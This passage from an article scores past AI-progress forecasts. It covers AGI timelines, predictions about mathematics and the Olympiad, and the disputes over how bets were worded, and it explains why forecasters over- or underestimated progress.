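| David Patterson: "zero chance" of no AGI, able to do all jobs, by the end of 2026 | 2025 | Due this month, almost certain to fail |
| Julian Schrittwieser: models work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | 2025 | Held, at a 50% success rate |
| OpenAI: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2025 | Too cautious |

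McLau's forecast missed narrowly. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with another company's model less than eleven months after his deadline. He had given his forecast a 60% chance, so his surprise was only 1.3 bits. Patterson gave no chance to being wrong, so his surprise would be infinite.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It judged three of the major predictions on track, two open and two too early to grade. It judged the prediction that openly available models would fade clearly wrong.

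### Which way each group erred

Whether forecasters expected too much or too little depended more on the kind of question than on which side they were on. Nearly everyone underestimated progress in mathematics, including LeCun, Christiano, the superforecasters, Metaculus users and even OpenAI, which was building the models. The exceptions were enthusiasts such as McLau and Taelin. But the enthusiasts overestimated how soon AI would match people at everything, and Marcus was right about this.

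A forecast that several abilities will all arrive by some date is much less likely to come true than a forecast about one of them. Suppose AGI requires ten separate abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by that date. If the chances are independent, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will arrive by then. Someone can be right to expect rapid progress on each ability and still predict AGI years too early.

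Two studies also found little connection between forecasters' accuracy and their outlook. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected powerful AI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it much later.

These forecasts are not a fair sample of what people believed. Taylor's collection leans towards people who expect a lot, as she says. The failed Facebook forecast is known because the person who made it revisited it, which few people do. People probably also grade a scenario like Kokotajlo's more often when they already remember it as accurate.

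Vague forecasts can't be scored. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano complained that he would look worse in hindsight simply because he kept offering numbers. Gwern similarly complained about people who called GPT-3's abilities predictable but had never written down what it would be able to do. Yudkowsky gave Amodei some credit for writing this down in advance.

Repeated denials score well, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they give no warning. If someone had said every January from 2010 to 2025 that no AI would win Olympiad gold within four years, they would have been right twelve times out of sixteen, but wrong in each of the last four years, when a warning would have been useful.

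MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, so one unexpected advance can make the forecasts for both wrong. The tournament's four AI questions are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than four unrelated questions would be.

Even the Olympiad bet, which was worded with unusual care, was open to dispute. The official challenge behind it required an open-source AI. Yudkowsky dropped that condition and asked only whether the ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Christiano argued on the page for a related market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that his wording was more precise. The result made it easier to choose between the wordings. Willison (2025) records in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half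 hours, like the contestants, without tools or internet access. Christiano accepted that the market should pay out, though one reader said they had by then lost track of the original disagreement.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who dismissed language models as toys until about 2021, asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a result that would prove them wrong. He had once been fairly sure that next-token prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. By March 2025, the only limit he could think of that might still hold was that models can't generate new knowledge. He found this claim very hard to state precisely, because "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems.
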